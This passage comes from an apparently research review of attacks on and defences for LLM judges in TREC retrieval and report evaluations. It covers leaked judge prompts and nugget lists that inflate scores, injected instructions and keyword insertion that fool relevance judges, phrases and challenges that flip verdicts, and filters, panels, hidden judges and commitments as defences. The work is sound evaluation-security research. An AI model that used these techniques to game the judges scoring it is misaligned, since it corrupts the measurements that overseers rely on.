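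These percentages depend heavily on the starting scores. Citation support cannot exceed 1, so a score that rises by 20% must have started at 0.83 or below, and a system that started at 0.95 could gain only about 5%. The starting scores were also not quite right, because a bug had removed the instructions from Crucible's own prompts. The companion paper reports that, with the bug fixed, the citation and nugget checks together raised citation support from 0.595 to 0.932, an increase of 57% (the paper's text gives 64%). With other retrieval methods, the increase was between 25% and 50%. So knowing the judge's prompts may raise scores by considerably more than the original 18% to 20%.

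### Why a near-perfect score was almost guaranteed

The citation filter and the judge use the same model and the same prompt, so any sentence that passes the filter should also pass the judge, apart from random variation in the model's output. A run sorted by a judge's labels gets a perfect nDCG from that judge for the same reason.

The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of knowing the prompt from the effect of using the same model. Developers who had AutoARGUE's prompts but ran them on another model would probably gain less, because the two models would disagree about some sentences. Dietz and colleagues did not test this. The unfiltered version of Crucible also used Llama, so even the baseline may have benefited from sharing a model with its judge.

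The leak gave Crucible the exact list of nuggets, including the correct answers, which Dietz and colleagues describe as a limiting case. They did not measure what a developer would gain from knowing half the list or a rough paraphrase of it. In the corrected results, Crucible's own guesses already gave a recall of 0.584, so even complete knowledge could not have raised recall by more than about 71%.

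A leaked list of nuggets exposes a different kind of weakness from a leaked prompt. Human assessors matching the reports against the same list would probably have given high recall too, because the reports did contain the listed facts. Such a report might even serve the requester better, since it answers the questions an assessor thought important. But its score would no longer show whether the system can work out what matters to the next person, for whom there is no list. Replacing the LLM judge with people would not solve this as long as developers could still see the nuggets.

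Only human readers could show how much of the gain was real, and the researchers compared just two reports on one request. One came from unmodified Crucible and the other from a version given the leaked prompts and nuggets. The researchers disagreed about which contained more relevant facts. Some liked the first report's many figures on court cases and settlements. The second report's citations pointed to passages that named the companies and people involved more clearly, and one team member trusted it more for this reason. On that basis, the researchers recommend that future systems adopt the citation filter, although it is also one of their attacks.

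The researchers call the near-perfect scores artifacts of insider knowledge and do not claim them as an achievement, though this doesn't prove that the scores were meaningless.

### The same filter at TREC 2025

Dietz and colleagues then submitted versions of Crucible to TREC's 2025 tracks, where the requests were new and the team could not see the human nuggets. In one track, RAGTIME, systems write reports from news in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. The citation filter raised citation support there from 0.83 to 0.99 under AutoARGUE, and all filtered runs scored between 0.97 and 0.99. In the RAG track, where human assessors checked the citations, Crucible's runs scored 0.59, 0.69 and 0.80. The researchers concluded that their attack had exposed a weakness in the judge's prompt.

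The comparison is suggestive, but the two tracks used different documents and requests and calculated citation scores differently. Dietz, Li and colleagues acknowledge in *HLTCOE Evaluation Team at TREC 2025* that all three runs assessors checked by hand had used the citation filter. The range of human figures, from 0.59 to 0.80, therefore reflects differences between filtered runs and doesn't show how the filter affected human-judged quality.

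*Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) made a better comparison possible by publishing human scores for the same runs that AutoARGUE had scored. Three of Crucible's runs extracted sentences in the same way and differed mainly in the filter. The second run kept only sentences whose citations passed AutoARGUE's own check, according to the run description published by TREC (2025).

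| Filter | Citation support, AutoARGUE | Citation support, human |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.827 | 0.487 |
| Citations | 0.946 | 0.541 |
| Citations and nuggets | 0.940 | 0.549 |

The citation filter raised AutoARGUE's score by 0.119 and the human score by 0.054. If the human scores are accurate, slightly less than half of AutoARGUE's gain reflected better citations. The relative gains are closer, at 14% and 11%.

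Most of the gap between AutoARGUE's scores and the assessors' existed without the filter. AutoARGUE scored the unfiltered run 0.340 higher than the assessors did, and the filter widened this gap to 0.405. Other teams' runs show similar gaps. For example, AutoARGUE gave the organisers' baseline 0.771, while human assessors gave it 0.550. Comparing 0.99 under the judge with 0.59 to 0.80 under human assessors therefore overstates the attack's effect, because much of the difference comes from the judge's general leniency.

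The filter seems to have done more damage to comparisons between filtered runs. The overview gives both AutoARGUE and human scores for eight of them. The AutoARGUE scores range from 0.920 to 0.961 and the human scores from 0.524 to 0.643, a spread about three times as wide. The two sets of scores order 15 of the 28 pairs of runs differently, which is no better than chance, and the run with the best human score is seventh of the eight under AutoARGUE. Across all the runs in the track, tau between the two sets of citation scores was 0.66, so AutoARGUE could generally distinguish good citations from bad. It could no longer do so among systems that had already removed everything it would reject. The same thing happened to UMBRELA when every system copied its labels.

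These eight runs were still good, however. Under human assessment, filtered versions of Crucible took the top four places for citation support among the multilingual runs. An organiser who used AutoARGUE to find the runs with the most reliable citations would have picked good ones but overestimated how good they were.

The human scores are also seriously flawed, because an error in distributing the work meant that assessors never checked 7,961 of the 25,032 pairs of sentences and citations. The organisers had GPT-5 Mini, an OpenAI model, judge those instead. On a sample of 1,000 pairs that people had judged, its precision and recall were both about 0.81. Lawrie and colleagues recalculated the scores under two extreme assumptions. The order of the runs hardly changed when they counted every unchecked pair as unsupported (tau 0.91), but it changed a lot when they counted them all as supported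 (tau 0.48). A difference of 0.05 between two runs could thus partly reflect which pairs went unchecked. The published averages also have no error bars, and assessors covered only 34 requests.

The RAGTIME figures for Crucible also need some care because they differ between sources. *Insider Knowledge* reports a rise from 0.83 to 0.99, the team's own TREC paper reports 0.778 for the unfiltered run and 0.922 for the matching filtered one, and the overview reports 0.827 and 0.946. The direction of the change is the same in all three, and its size is roughly similar.

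### How well systems predict human nuggets

The 44% to 59% gain in recall depends on a complete leak, which organisers can prevent by keeping the list secret. Dietz and colleagues worry more about a system that can guess the list without a leak. In one case, Crucible guessed a human nugget, the question of how much a court had ordered Bayer, the maker of Roundup, to pay a particular plaintiff.

An answer can cover a nugget that the system did not guess. Crucible wrote one sentence to answer its own question about how many Roundup cases Bayer had lost, but the sentence also mentioned what the plaintiffs had alleged, which answered a different question on the human list. A recall of 0.584 therefore does not mean that Crucible predicted 58% of the nuggets. The figure may also be somewhat too high. Crucible ranks its guesses with a classifier, which the team trained on human nuggets from NeuCLIR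 2024 for the 2025 tracks. If the NeuCLIR experiments used the same classifier, it had already been trained on the answers.

On the new requests in RAGTIME, Crucible did no better than other systems. AutoARGUE gave most Crucible runs a nugget coverage between 0.30 and 0.35, and the track median was 0.33. Under human assessment, Crucible's nine usable runs covered 0.14 to 0.18, and no team's best run scored much above 0.23. RAGTIME counts a nugget as covered only if the sentence's citations also support it, so part of the shortfall comes from poor citations. Even so, these scores are far below the 0.97 or more that the complete leak produced.

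Better guesses seemed to help somewhat. When Crucible chose its nuggets with the classifier instead of taking the most frequent ones, its coverage under AutoARGUE rose from 0.27 to 0.33. The human scores can't confirm this, because the weaker run's coverage was only 0.012 in them. The overview also lists no automatic score for that run, which suggests a problem with its data.

Another 2025 track, DRAGUN, measured prediction more directly. Its systems help readers check a news article, and in one task they proposed questions a careful reader should investigate. Assessors compared these with questions other people had written, giving 1 point for a very similar question and 0.5 for a similar one. The team's three attempts scored 0.36, 0.49 and 0.62, against a median of 0.57 for all participants. The best attempt used one of Anthropic's Claude models with a revised prompt.

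Scores around 0.6 suggest that current systems can broadly anticipate a fair share of what people will ask. However, the team found no strong topic-by-topic correlation between how well it predicted the questions and how well its reports scored. A system that predicts the questions still has to find the answers and cite sources for them, whereas Crucible was also given the answers in the leak simulation. Filtering DRAGUN reports by the system's own nuggets raised the score only from 0.166 to 0.173, which was not statistically significant.

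Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DoGMaTiQ*, compared machine-made nuggets with human ones more closely, though in detail for only one request. They ran their nugget-generating program on a NeuCLIR request about a meteorite, for which assessors had written ten nuggets, and judged only two of the ten to be clear matches. Several others came close. For example, the assessor asked what organic compounds scientists had found in the meteorite, and the program produced a question about what sugars they had found. Both questions had the same answers, so a report written for the machine's list would have covered more than two of the human nuggets.

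### When a language model writes the nuggets

Guessing the evaluator's nuggets should be easier when they also come from a language model, and Li and colleagues found some evidence of this in the RAGTIME data. They generated one set of nuggets for 16 requests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and another with Llama, then used AutoARGUE to score 59 runs with each set. They compared each ranking with AutoARGUE's ranking from human nuggets. With Claude's nuggets, tau was 0.73, so the two rankings disagreed on 13% of pairs. With Llama's, tau was only 0.32, and the rankings disagreed on 34% of pairs.

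Ten of the 59 runs came from Crucible, which had used Llama to generate its own nuggets. Li and colleagues report that these runs stood out because their scores under Llama's nuggets were far too high compared with their scores under human ones. The evaluator and the system had generated similar lists without any leak, because they used the same model in much the same way. Both summarised the documents, then drew questions from the summaries, merged the paraphrases, and ranked the results by 19 quality features. Several researchers had also worked on both programs. Because the system and evaluator shared almost their entire method, sharing only a model might have a smaller effect.

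Li and colleagues say that Claude's nuggets avoided the problem, but they expect those nuggets would give an unfair advantage to a version of Crucible running on Claude. They did not test this. Llama's poor result may instead have occurred because its nuggets were less tailored to whoever had asked for the report.

The damage looks smaller when the comparison is with a ranking for which human assessors both wrote and matched the nuggets. Claude's and Llama's nuggets had the same tau against that ranking, 0.505, and Claude's did better on a version of tau that gives more weight to the top of the ranking (0.38 against 0.29). Human nuggets matched by AutoARGUE reached a tau of only 0.58, so much of the disagreement with human assessment arises when the judge matches nuggets to sentences, whoever wrote the nuggets.

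Many evaluations now fall between these cases because a model drafts the nuggets and people edit them, as in one setting of TREC's 2025 RAG track. Dietz (2026) argues in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that this gives much weaker protection than it seems to. People who see a model's suggestion before forming their own opinion tend to accept it, especially under time pressure. The edited list then stays close to the model's draft, and a system that uses a similar model can predict it. Dietz proposes that people first mark or note what matters to them, and that the model only reword their notes as questions and look for the answers in each report.

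The argument is plausible, but neither Dietz nor Li and colleagues measured how well a system can predict an edited list. To measure this, one group of assessors could write nuggets from scratch while another edits a model's draft for the same requests. Researchers could then count how many nuggets from each list a system guesses. Lawrie and colleagues planned a task for RAGTIME's 2026 edition that would provide half of this comparison. Participants would submit the questions they think a report should answer, and assessors would match these against the track's own nuggets.

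## Tests of defences built into the judge

Organisers can try to make the judge itself harder to fool by filtering the text it reads, asking it for a different kind of verdict, or combining several judgments into one. Several of these changes improve agreement with human assessors, but filtering is the only one with separate published results for relevance judges reading altered passages.

### Removing inserted text before the judge reads it

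PromptArmor is a filter that looks for hidden instructions in a text and deletes them before another model reads it. Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) designed it for AI agents, which read material such as emails or web pages and act on a user's behalf. The filter asks an ordinary language model whether the text contains an injected instruction and, if so, has the model copy it out. A program then finds and deletes those words, allowing for small differences in spacing and punctuation. The filter needs no special training and can run on the same model as the agent it protects.

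Shi and colleagues tested the filter on 629 simulated attacks on agents that handled banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. Without a defence, at least one of four kinds of attack succeeded in 55% of cases. With GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or o4-mini as the filter, the rate fell below 1%, and the filter wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of clean texts. With GPT-3.5, 7% of attacks succeeded and the filter wrongly flagged 11% of clean texts.

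These results may not carry over to relevance judging. An instruction to send money to a stranger clearly doesn't belong in a request to pay a bill, and the filter can use that mismatch to detect it. Text that tells a judge how to grade is closer to the judge's task, and a query repeated in a passage isn't an instruction.

Vo and colleagues tested PromptArmor on the two open-weight judges from their insertion experiment, in the same eight languages. Besides instructions and queries, they inserted reworded queries and distractors, which are natural-sounding text that the researchers had checked by hand to be irrelevant. The table shows how often each judge still graded a passage above its human label after filtering.

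| Inserted text | GPT-OSS-20B, English | GPT-OSS-20B, other languages | Qwen3-32B, English | Qwen3-32B, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 25% | 19–20% | 30% | 28–29% |
| Query | 21% | 19–20% | 29% | 28–30% |
| Reworded query | 23% | 19–20% | 32% | 27–28% |
| Distractor | 24% | 18–22% | 35% | 28–33% |

The filter removed most of the effect of instructions. Without it, English instructions had produced false-positive rates of 69% for GPT-OSS and 54% for Qwen3. The baseline rates for unaltered passages are 22% and 26% in the paper's table but 19% and 23% in its text.

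Vo and colleagues also say that PromptArmor usually fails to detect an inserted query, because models don't regard one as an injection. Their table doesn't support this. For GPT-OSS, the rates for queries after filtering are all below the table's baseline and at most two points above the baseline given in the text. For Qwen3, they are a few points above the baseline, but so are the rates for instructions, which the researchers say the filter handles well.

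The most likely explanation is that the table reports a different filter from the one they criticise. They also modified PromptArmor to look for queries explicitly, and say this version removes nearly all direct copies. The table's heading is only "PromptArmor", and it is unclear from the paper which version produced the figures, though they fit the modified version better.

The filter could also have lowered the rates by deleting genuine text, since a judge given less of a passage may grade it lower. Vo and colleagues read the filter's output and found that it sometimes removed or altered legitimate content. After filtering of query insertions, GPT-OSS graded 4% to 7% of passages below the human label, compared with 3% of unaltered passages in the table (the text gives 5%). They did not report results for clean passages that had gone through the filter, which would also show whether Qwen3's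 remaining excess comes from surviving attacks or from the filter's own edits. It seems quite possible that the edits are responsible, because Qwen3's rates after filtering are almost the same for instructions and queries in every language.

The distractor results are the best evidence that the filter misses something. In English, Qwen3's rate with distractors was 35%, nine points above the table's baseline, but distractors had little effect on GPT-OSS. Vo and colleagues give no rates for unfiltered distractors, so it is unclear whether the filter removed any of them. Reworded queries had a smaller effect, again mainly in English.

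A filter that looks for queries would probably also damage honest pages, since many use a common question as a heading and then answer it. Tamber and Lin instead trained classifiers to recognise inserted content. The classifiers showed some promise but performed inconsistently on unfamiliar topics and writing styles, even when the inserted text was always potentially hateful.

### Grades and comparisons

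UMBRELA grades each passage on its own. A judge could instead read two passages and choose the better one. Research on other tasks has produced opposite findings about which format is harder to manipulate.

Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, looked for short phrases that would raise the score of any text they were added to. They found the phrases with a small model and tried them on Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-3.5, which were judging summaries and dialogue. When the judges gave absolute scores, a phrase could raise the score to the maximum whatever the quality of the text. The judges were much more resistant when they compared texts. The models are now old, but the study shows that an attacker can find a phrase that works on a judge without having access to it.

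Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found that judges were easier to manipulate when they compared two responses than when they scored each one separately. They recorded which of two chatbot responses each judge preferred, had another model rewrite the losing response to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and then asked the judge again. Across four Llama and Qwen judges, the preference flipped in about 35% of cases with comparisons and 9% with absolute scores.

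The difference may come partly from how the formats treat ties. Tripathi and colleagues separately tested responses that followed their instructions equally well and differed only in style. Absolute scoring gave both responses the same score in 85% to 93% of cases, whereas judges called a tie in only 2% to 7% of pairwise comparisons. A judge that has to pick a winner between equally good responses may have only style to go on. Absolute scoring ignores small differences in style, but it may also miss small differences in quality.

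These findings are compatible because the two studies tested very different manipulations, and neither format is safer against every kind. Raina and colleagues used phrases selected for their effect on a model's scores, and Tripathi and colleagues used ordinary changes of tone.

No published study appears to have compared how relevance judges handle manipulated passages when grading them one at a time and when comparing them in pairs. The nearest tests are on rankers. Yin and colleagues had a ranker choose between two documents, inserted an instruction into the one it rejected, and counted how often it switched. *The Ranking Blind Spot* (2025) treats this as a weakness of comparison itself, separate from the general problem of injected text. An altered passage graded alone can affect only its own grade, but in a comparison it shares a prompt with another passage and can affect that passage's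 result too.

Comparisons also require many more judgments. A pool of 360 passages, the average for UMBRELA in 2024, needs 360 absolute grades, but comparing every pair would take 64,620 judgments, or twice that to show each pair in both orders. An organiser could compare only some of the pairs, but would still have to convert the results into grades before calculating nDCG.

### Asking the judge to reconsider

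Dutta and Moharir (2026) found in *Stability vs. Manipulability* that asking a judge to reconsider, which organisers might do to catch mistakes, can do harm. They had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini choose between chatbot responses for 100 prompts. When they repeated the question, only 2 of 200 verdicts changed, and none changed after a neutral request to reconsider. But when a follow-up message argued for the response the judge had rejected, 49% of verdicts flipped. Messages claiming that experts disagreed flipped 74%.

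Of these reversals, 64% of those that the researchers could check against human preferences moved away from the human choice. The judges' stated confidence did not help identify fragile verdicts, since it was always at least 70 out of 100. Disagreement between the two judges was a more useful sign, as verdicts flipped in 75% of cases where the judges had initially disagreed and 43% where they had agreed.

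In a second experiment, Dutta and Moharir chose which response to argue for regardless of the judge's first verdict. Only 19.4% of verdicts changed, and the judges did not move overall towards the response being argued for. If the neutral request again changed nothing, the published figures imply that messages supporting the original verdict overturned it about as often as messages opposing it (roughly 21% and 18%). The judges seem to have responded more to being challenged than to the argument itself. That 18% is hard to reconcile with the 49% in the first experiment, so the 49% is a poor guide to how often a challenge would succeed elsewhere.

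This attack requires a conversation with the judge, which UMBRELA doesn't allow. The risk would arise if organisers let participants appeal a grade or had a second model argue with the first. The study also shows that repeating a judgment is a weak test, because a judge can give the same answer every time and still change it under pressure.

### Grading several criteria separately

Criteria-based judging divides relevance into parts. Farzi and Dietz (2025), in *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments*, used four separate prompts to grade each passage from 0 to 3:

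- exactness, or how precisely the passage answers the query;
- topicality, or whether it is about the whole query and not just one word of it;
- coverage, or how much of it deals with the query and related topics;
- contextual fit, or whether it provides useful background.

A fifth prompt gives the model the query, the passage and these four grades, and asks for a final label. In a simpler version, a program adds the grades. A total of 10 to 12 becomes a 3, 7 to 9 becomes a 2, 5 or 6 becomes a 1, and anything lower becomes a 0.

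Farzi and Dietz tested the method only for agreement with human assessors. On data from TREC's 2023 Deep Learning track, it reached a tau of 0.95 with Llama 3 8B, compared with 0.93 for UMBRELA on the same model. With Llama 3.3 70B the two were nearly equal. The method took more than five times as long as UMBRELA on the 8B model.

The method's individual labels were much less accurate than its ranking of systems. With the 8B model, 39% of labels matched the assessors' exactly. The method gave a grade of 2 or 3 to 814 (41%) of the 1,994 passages that assessors had graded 0. The researchers say that this leniency applied evenly to all the systems they tested, but a developer who optimised against the judge could still exploit it.

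Separate criteria could help against keyword insertion, because a passage that repeats the query without answering it should get a low grade for exactness. But the final label also depends on how the method combines the grades. Suppose such a passage gets 0 for exactness, 3 for topicality and 2 for each of the other two criteria. The total is 7, so the simpler version labels it a 2. Capping the label at 1 whenever exactness is 0 would prevent this, but would make the result depend heavily on one grade.

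The criteria offer less protection against injected instructions. The same model reads the whole passage in all five prompts, so an instruction could affect every grade and the final label. Vo and colleagues don't separate the results for their criteria-based prompt from those for UMBRELA's, so their figures don't show whether this happens.

### Panels of judges

A panel has several models judge each passage and combines their answers, for example by majority vote. TREC's 2025 RAG track used a panel, but its organisers reported only how well the panel agreed with assessors.

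A majority vote helps only if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose that ten worthless passages, numbered 1 to 10, contain inserted text, and that each of three judges wrongly accepts two of them.

| How far the errors overlap | Judge A accepts | Judge B accepts | Judge C accepts | Majority accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 5, 6 | none |
| On one passage | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 1, 4 | 1 |
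| Completely | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |

Each judge has an error rate of 20% in every row, but the panel's rate is 0%, 10% or 20%. In the last row, the organiser pays for three judges and gets the same error rate as with one.

A panel can even do worse than its individual judges. If an attack fools each of three judges 60% of the time, independently of the others, it fools at least two of them 65% of the time. Majority voting improves accuracy when each judge is right more than half the time, which is no longer true under a strong attack.

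In practice, the errors of different models overlap a good deal. Researchers often express this as the number of independent judges that would provide as much evidence as the panel:

effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

A panel of k judges is worth k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent judges, where r is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.391 for a panel of nine, which makes it worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open-weight judges had a lower correlation of 0.206 and were worth about 3.5 independent judges. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors, though the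 choice of family made a difference on one dataset.

Neither study used relevance labels or tried to fool its judges. Some of the shared errors may also come from wrong reference answers, because a panel that unanimously gives the right answer would then be marked wrong. The figures are still a reason not to treat agreement among models as strong confirmation. They also cover only accidental errors, whereas an attacker would look for text that works on many models at once, as Raina and colleagues' phrases did.

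In Vo and colleagues' results, the two judges' unfiltered false-positive rates for English instructions add up to 123%. If both judged the same passages, they must have both overrated at least 23% of them, and a two-judge panel that took the lower grade would have overrated those passages too. This rule would have worked much better against instructions in Thai, which raised Qwen3's rate but not GPT-OSS's. However, it would also underrate more of the relevant passages.

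### Programs written by a language model

In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues (2026) removed the language model from the grading step. For each query, they had Claude Opus 5.5 write three short Python programs, which graded every passage in the pool. Each program searches a passage for words, phrases, numbers and dates to determine whether it is on the subject, contains some answer, contains the exact answer and is dedicated to the query. A fixed formula turns these four results into a grade from 0 to 3, and the final label is the average of the three programs' grades, rounded down. For a query about when the Salvation Army was founded, one program looks for a sentence about its founding that includes one of two likely years.

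Writing the programs costs $0.17 to $0.49 per query, and grading with them is then almost free. Anyone can read the programs, and they give the same labels every time.

Like criteria-based judging, this method has been tested only for agreement. Agichtein and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when two sets of labels match perfectly. On the 2019 to 2021 Deep Learning tracks, the programs scored between 0.48 and 0.65, about the same as Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a judge. They did worse than Sonnet on the 2023 track and on two collections of documents with more detailed queries. Tau between system rankings was 0.87 to 0.91 for the 2019 to 2022 tracks, but only 0.24 among the ten best runs from 2022. Showing Opus sixteen human labels for each query raised the 0.24 to 0.69.

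A program that only matches text can't follow an instruction in the passage it is grading, which should rule out the most effective attack in Vo and colleagues' experiments. But an instruction could still reach Opus, which reads five passages from the query's own pool as examples of the text format when it writes the programs. If 10 passages in a pool of 360 contained an instruction, the chance that Opus would read at least one of them is about 13%. An organiser could prevent this by taking the examples from another source.

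Keyword insertion may be a bigger problem, because most of the programs' decisions depend on words and phrases. All three programs rejected a passage explaining cold bridging in buildings, which the assessor had graded 2, because it never used the expected phrase. A bad passage might pass if someone added the right words. The programs do more than count query words, though. For a query about the name of a baby nurse, Sonnet gave a 2 to a passage that said the name Fatima means "baby's nurse", while the programs correctly gave it a 0. Agichtein and colleagues leave keyword stuffing to future work.

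They also warn that a developer could read a published program and tune a ranker to its rules, though they did not test this. It would be easy to try because a program takes a few thousandths of a second per passage and costs nothing to run. Withholding the programs until teams have submitted their runs would stop developers from tuning to them directly, but developers could still have the same model write similar programs for less than a dollar per query.

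The three programs form a kind of panel and have the same weakness as other panels. Averaging them raised alpha by only 0.016 to 0.031 over a single program, and all three failed on cold bridging for the same reason. Their disagreements also didn't show which queries they handled badly.

Combining different methods may work better than combining similar models. On 7,402 passages from 2022, Agichtein and colleagues counted errors of two or more grades by four judges: the programs, the programs written with human labels, Sonnet, and a small classifier trained on human labels. Only one of the four made such an error on 1,331 passages, and all four did on 47. If their errors were independent, all four would be expected to err together on less than one passage, so the methods share some weaknesses, unless the assessors were wrong about those 47. Nobody has yet tested such a combination on manipulated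 passages. Keyword insertion would be a natural first test, since the programs look for particular words and some LLM judges give such words too much weight.

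## Keeping the judge hidden until systems are submitted

Organisers can also leave the judge unchanged but hide it from teams until they have submitted their systems. A team that submits its run before anyone has chosen the judge can't tune the run to that judge's exact prompt. The most developed plan of this kind is TREC Auto-Judge, which NIST's *Call for Participation* for TREC lists as a new track for 2026. It compares LLM judges on answers teams wrote for other TREC tracks.

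### How TREC Auto-Judge works

Dietz, Farzi and colleagues, in *TREC Auto-Judge*, proposed the track, and Farzi, Hagen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Judge*, describe its software and pilot data. The track has no search task of its own. It takes queries, answers and human labels from other tracks, called host tracks, in the following order:

1. Teams in the host tracks submit their answers, usually in August.
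2. The Auto-Judge organisers replace the names of teams and runs with codes and release the answers, which nobody has graded yet.
3. Other teams build judges, which score every answer.
4. Human assessors grade the answers, and the organisers keep the grades secret until the cycle ends.
5. The organisers compare each judge's ranking of the systems, and its individual grades, with those of the assessors.
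6. They delay the public release of the human rankings and labels further.

According to its website, TREC Auto-Judge 2026 has two host tracks. The organisers released the answers on 26 August and moved the deadline for judges from 30 September to 14 October. Human assessments will follow the TREC conference, which TREC (2026) has scheduled for 16–18 November, so as of October 2026 there are no results.

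The order of the first and third steps protects most against manipulation, because the teams finish their systems before the judges are ready. The codes in the second step keep a judge's developers from favouring teams with a good reputation, which matters because the organisers also accept scores that people have produced by hand. The codes don't hide the text, though, so a team that entered both a host track and Auto-Judge could recognise its own answers. *Crucible @ Rag4Reports* describes a similar overlap in another challenge, where Dietz and Yang entered both parts with a judge and a report writer that work from the same kind of nugget list.

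Releasing the labels late keeps models from training on them, since a model that had memorised the labels would look like an excellent judge. In Auto-Judge, the judges score the answers before the labels exist. Farzi and colleagues acknowledge, however, that a model may already have seen the queries if a host track took them from old search logs. While the labels are secret, teams can score their judges through an online service. Each score reveals a little about the labels, so a team that tried hundreds of versions could gradually fit its judge to them unless the organisers limited the number of attempts.

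Teams can submit their judges as software through TIRA, a platform that runs participants' programs on data the participants need not see. Fröbe (2023) describes a version for search experiments, in which organisers supply the documents, queries, labels and scoring method, and participants supply software or finished runs. For Auto-Judge, a team packages its judge in a container, a file that holds the program and everything it needs to run. TIRA can also give the judge access to a language model on TIRA's servers. The organisers can run the same judge again on new queries or with a newer model. They could not do this with only a table of scores, so teams are asked in the 2026 instructions to submit both the scores and the code.

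### Testing judges with altered documents

Auto-Judge also gives organisers control over the documents a judge reads. To check a citation, a judge's software requests the cited document through an interface, and the organisers decide what the interface returns. They can therefore run a judge once on the original document and once on a version with an inserted passage. The program is the same both times, so any difference in the grades beyond the model's usual random variation must come from the insertion. The judge's developers wouldn't know which documents had changed.

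This test works only on judges that read the cited documents. A judge that applies UMBRELA's prompt to the answer alone would not receive the inserted passage. To test such a judge, organisers would have to alter the answers instead, which TIRA also allows. As in any insertion experiment, they would need a neutral insertion for comparison and people to grade the altered versions.

Farzi and colleagues published no results from tests of this kind, and no other results appear to have come out by October 2026. The proposal schedules adversarial tests for the track's second year. In the first year, the organisers will rank judges by their agreement with assessors and name the judge with the highest average agreement as the best. They will then encourage researchers to use it whenever human labels are unavailable, and plan to publish the submitted software. Researchers could therefore adopt a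 public judge before anyone has tested how easily it can be manipulated.

In 2025, Dietz and colleagues proposed an annual competition with three kinds of entry: search systems, judges, and methods of altering documents to test the other two. Auto-Judge and its host tracks so far provide the first two but not the third.

### Results of the first baselines

Farzi and colleagues tried some simple judges on 28 runs from TREC 2025's DRAGUN track, 51 from RAG and 59 from RAGTIME. One judge was a fixed formula without a language model, which weighted the BM25 score at 30%, the presence of query words at 30%, the share of the query's terms covered at 20% and length at 20%. The other judges used Llama 3.1 or Qwen2.5, two older models with about 70 billion parameters, to give a grade from 0 to 3. They used UMBRELA's prompt for RAG and RAGTIME and a prompt about assessing a news article's credibility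 for DRAGUN. The table shows tau between each judge's ranking and the official one.

| Judge | DRAGUN | RAG | RAGTIME, nugget coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed formula | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

The formula did best on DRAGUN, where it ordered 23% of pairs differently from the official ranking, compared with 28% for Qwen and 30% for Llama. On a version of tau that gives more weight to the top systems, it did worse than both models. A developer could raise the formula's score by adding query words to an answer of the right length. If organisers chose among these three judges by ordinary tau alone, they would pick the one easiest to manipulate.

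The RAGTIME figures measure agreement with another language-model judge, not with people. As Farzi and colleagues note, the official scores they used came from AutoARGUE, which ran on Llama 3.3. They suggest that this explains why Llama 3.1 did slightly better than Qwen on RAGTIME and worse on the other two tracks. The difference in nugget coverage is tiny, about 15 of 1,711 pairs, but it is larger on RAGTIME's combined measure of coverage and citation quality (0.54 against 0.47). Even when the labels are secret, a comparison like this one can reward a judge for resembling the official judge.

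### Whether to publish the judge's details

Balog and colleagues want researchers to publish every judge's model, prompt and settings because a judge's grades can change with the model, the wording of the prompt and even the order of the documents. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether two studies used comparable judges.

Dietz and colleagues want campaigns to hide these details from developers, rotate or combine several judges, and have people audit the results where possible. In their later *Insider Knowledge*, leaked prompts and nuggets raised Crucible's scores nearly to 1. That paper also suggests hiding nugget lists, varying prompts and reserving models for evaluation, but it does not test whether these measures would have reduced the gain.

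The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Balog and colleagues mainly advise researchers who are writing up an experiment, when the systems already exist, while Dietz and colleagues advise campaigns whose participants are still building their systems. The 2025 paper that recommends that campaigns hide their judges also says the best judges should ideally be open source, so that researchers can later use them to label documents the original assessors missed. Publishing the judge after participants submit their runs would satisfy both positions.

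### Committing to a judge in advance

Secrecy creates a new problem, because organisers who haven't announced their judge could change it after seeing the runs. They might do so to help a particular team, or just because the first judge produced a strange ranking. Neither set of guidelines describes a way to rule this out, but cryptography has a standard one, called a commitment:

1. The organisers write a file that contains the model version, the full prompt, the settings and the rule for turning grades into scores. They add a long random string.
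2. A program computes the file's hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character.
3. The organisers publish the hash and keep the file secret.
4. The teams submit their runs.
5. The organisers publish the file, and anyone can recompute the hash to check that it matches.

The random string prevents participants from guessing the file's contents. Without it, they could write out the most likely versions, such as UMBRELA's prompt with each leading model, hash each one, and check for a match with the published hash.

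A matching hash proves that the description didn't change, but not that the organisers used the judge it describes. Others can check this by running the judge again and comparing the labels. That is difficult with a commercial model because, as Dietz and colleagues note, vendors may update or retire a version without notice. With an open-weight model, the organisers can include a hash of the model's weights in the file. A commitment can't stop an organiser from privately telling a favoured team what the file contains, and it makes honest mistakes harder to correct. If the organisers find an error in the prompt after the deadline, they should publish scores from both the original and the corrected version.

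### What disclosure costs a reusable collection

The commitment protects only runs submitted before the organisers publish the file. Anyone who builds a system afterwards can use the judge as a reranker, or copy its labels if the organisers have published those too, as they did for the 2024 track. A high score for a run submitted before publication is therefore stronger evidence than the same score for a later system.

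Organisers could keep the judge secret permanently and score later systems themselves, perhaps by running them on TIRA. They would then have to maintain the service for as long as people used the collection, and readers would have to trust scores they couldn't reproduce. Organisers could also introduce a new judge every year, but then researchers couldn't tell whether a higher score in the second year came from a better system or a more lenient judge.

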